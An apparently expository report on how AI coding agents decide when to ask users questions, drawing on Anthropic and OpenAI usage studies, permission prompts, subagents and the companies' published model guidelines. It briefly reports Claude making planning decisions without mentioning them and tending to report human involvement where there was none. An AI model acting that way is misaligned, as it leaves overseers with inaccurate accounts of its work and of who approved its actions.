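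Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is different from knowing the tool. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts. The rating depended partly on how precisely users worded their directions, so the result may largely mean that an agent can do more by itself when its instructions leave fewer gaps.

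In the same study, users made on average about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude made the other roughly 30 per cent of the planning decisions. Users had handed over some of these on purpose, and others were probably gaps that Claude filled without mentioning them. The classifier recorded who decided, but not whether the user would have wanted a say.

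### One person supervising several agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, during one week in June 2026. It counts agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads for more than 30 overlapping seconds. About two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once (63.9 per cent of those with personal accounts and 67.4 per cent of those with company accounts). Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7 per cent never did, and 28.6 per cent had five or more working at once at some point.

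OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the product well, so most workplaces have not reached this level of use. The count of running agents may also understate how many depend on one person, because it leaves out agents that have ended their turn with a question and need that person's attention.

People are also handing over larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a language model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, the figure was 25.6 per cent. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work, so an agent often begins its largest piece of work when it has heard least from the user. Gulati and colleagues found with their delayed answers that a question about the goal also helps most at this stage.

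Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

Accounts of the study differ on how long agents wait for people. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80 per cent of session delays to such waiting, which could be true even if delays were rare. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as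 showing that agents wait for people longer than they work, which fits the first version.

Even so, an agent waiting for input may have finished its work rather than asked a question. If it finishes a job at noon and gets its next instruction at four, it has waited four hours without asking anything. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses little computing power, so a long wait may do no harm unless somebody needs the result.

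Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what the agents are doing. According to the Korean summary, meta-work's share rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite the study as describing employees who build tools to sort out which of their agents' competing requests need attention first. Each request may take a few seconds to answer, but the person also has to build and maintain a system for deciding which to read.

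### How products let an agent ask

The simplest way for a software agent to ask is to end its turn with a question. Claude Code and Codex also have dedicated question tools, which can show the user several answers to choose from. Trinh and colleagues found that agents seldom used these tools under standard settings.

A separate planning stage lets the agent ask questions before it builds anything on a wrong assumption. This works well for gaps that are visible in the request. Some products then discourage questions once the work begins. This saves the user time, but it gives the agent a reason to guess if it discovers a contradiction halfway through.

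An agent chooses when to ask a question, but the harness shows a permission prompt whenever the agent is about to take certain kinds of action, however confident it is. The prompt gives the user a chance to stop an agent that has misunderstood the task but is too confident to ask about it. But a user who has to approve every small edit may stop reading the prompts. If the user turns on automatic approval, the prompts disappear, and the only remaining checks are the agent's own decision to ask and the user's attention.

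Developers can also run an agent from a script, with nobody there to reply. The agent then has to look up what it needs, infer it, or stop with the task unfinished. Anthropic excluded scripted runs from its study of expertise, although they make up a substantial share of activity. Its figures for questions and interruptions also come only from interactive sessions, so they don't cover how agents handle missing information in scripted runs.

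Some companies adjust the threshold at which their agents pass difficult cases to people, depending on staffing. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can change the thresholds for its customer-service agents when it is short of staff. This agrees with the decision models, in which an agent should ask less readily when the person's time is scarce. However, customers bear the risk, because the agent may guess in cases it would have passed to a person if more staff were available.

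Asking a person becomes even harder when agents delegate to other agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how Claude Code hands parts of a task to subagents, which work in parallel. The user no longer sees a single thread of actions, so they may never learn that a subagent is unsure about something they could settle. Anthropic says it is still exploring ways to coordinate the subagents.

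### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, describing how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This resembles weighing the value of information, but "as appropriate" does not set a threshold for asking.

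In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent may therefore choose a file name without asking, but it should be much more careful about deleting the file.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Relying more on memory should mean fewer questions, though stored preferences can become outdated and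 don't amount to permission. OpenAI also wants models to be truthful about what they do and what they are unsure of, which gives an agent a reason to state its assumptions.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The difficult cases for deciding whether to ask a person are those where a guess is probably right and a mistake would be annoying but not disastrous.

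Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude in a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the time.

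The two companies mostly agree. Both want agents to settle small details themselves and take more care as the consequences grow, and neither gives a number for how sure an agent should be. OpenAI's 2025 wording emphasizes the assumption and whether the action depends on it, while Anthropic's emphasizes timing and whether the action can be undone.

Suppose an agent is about to spend an hour on a sales report and doesn't know whether the user wants it by region or by product. OpenAI's 2025 wording favours asking first, because the whole report depends on the answer. Under Anthropic's wording, the agent could send the question, start on the version it thinks more likely, and note its choice. But OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details, and Anthropic doesn't forbid asking first, so either company's agent could reasonably do either. Its behaviour will depend more on its training and harness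 than on this wording.

### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites a Reuters story. Anthropic says in its February study that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In *Trustworthy agents*, it calls getting agents to pursue the right goals one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

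The usage data give some support to the idea that training has had an effect, since 24 per cent of Claude Code's stops are to clarify vague requests or get approval. But a list of reasons for stopping leaves out the times when the agent should have stopped and didn't. Agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about rules missing from their instructions, though that test doesn't measure how often this causes trouble in real work.

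The rule about irreversible steps is the most important one to check. For its February study, Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions taken through the interface that other companies use to build on Claude. About 0.8 per cent, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Safeguards such as restricted permissions or required approval appeared to cover 80 per cent of all the actions, and a person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent. Anthropic found that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

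Those percentages cover all the actions, not the irreversible ones specifically. A safeguard may also be part of the customer's software and not depend on the model's judgement. To test whether Claude follows its constitution here, Anthropic would have to identify which of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions relied on something the user had never said, then count how often Claude asked before taking them.
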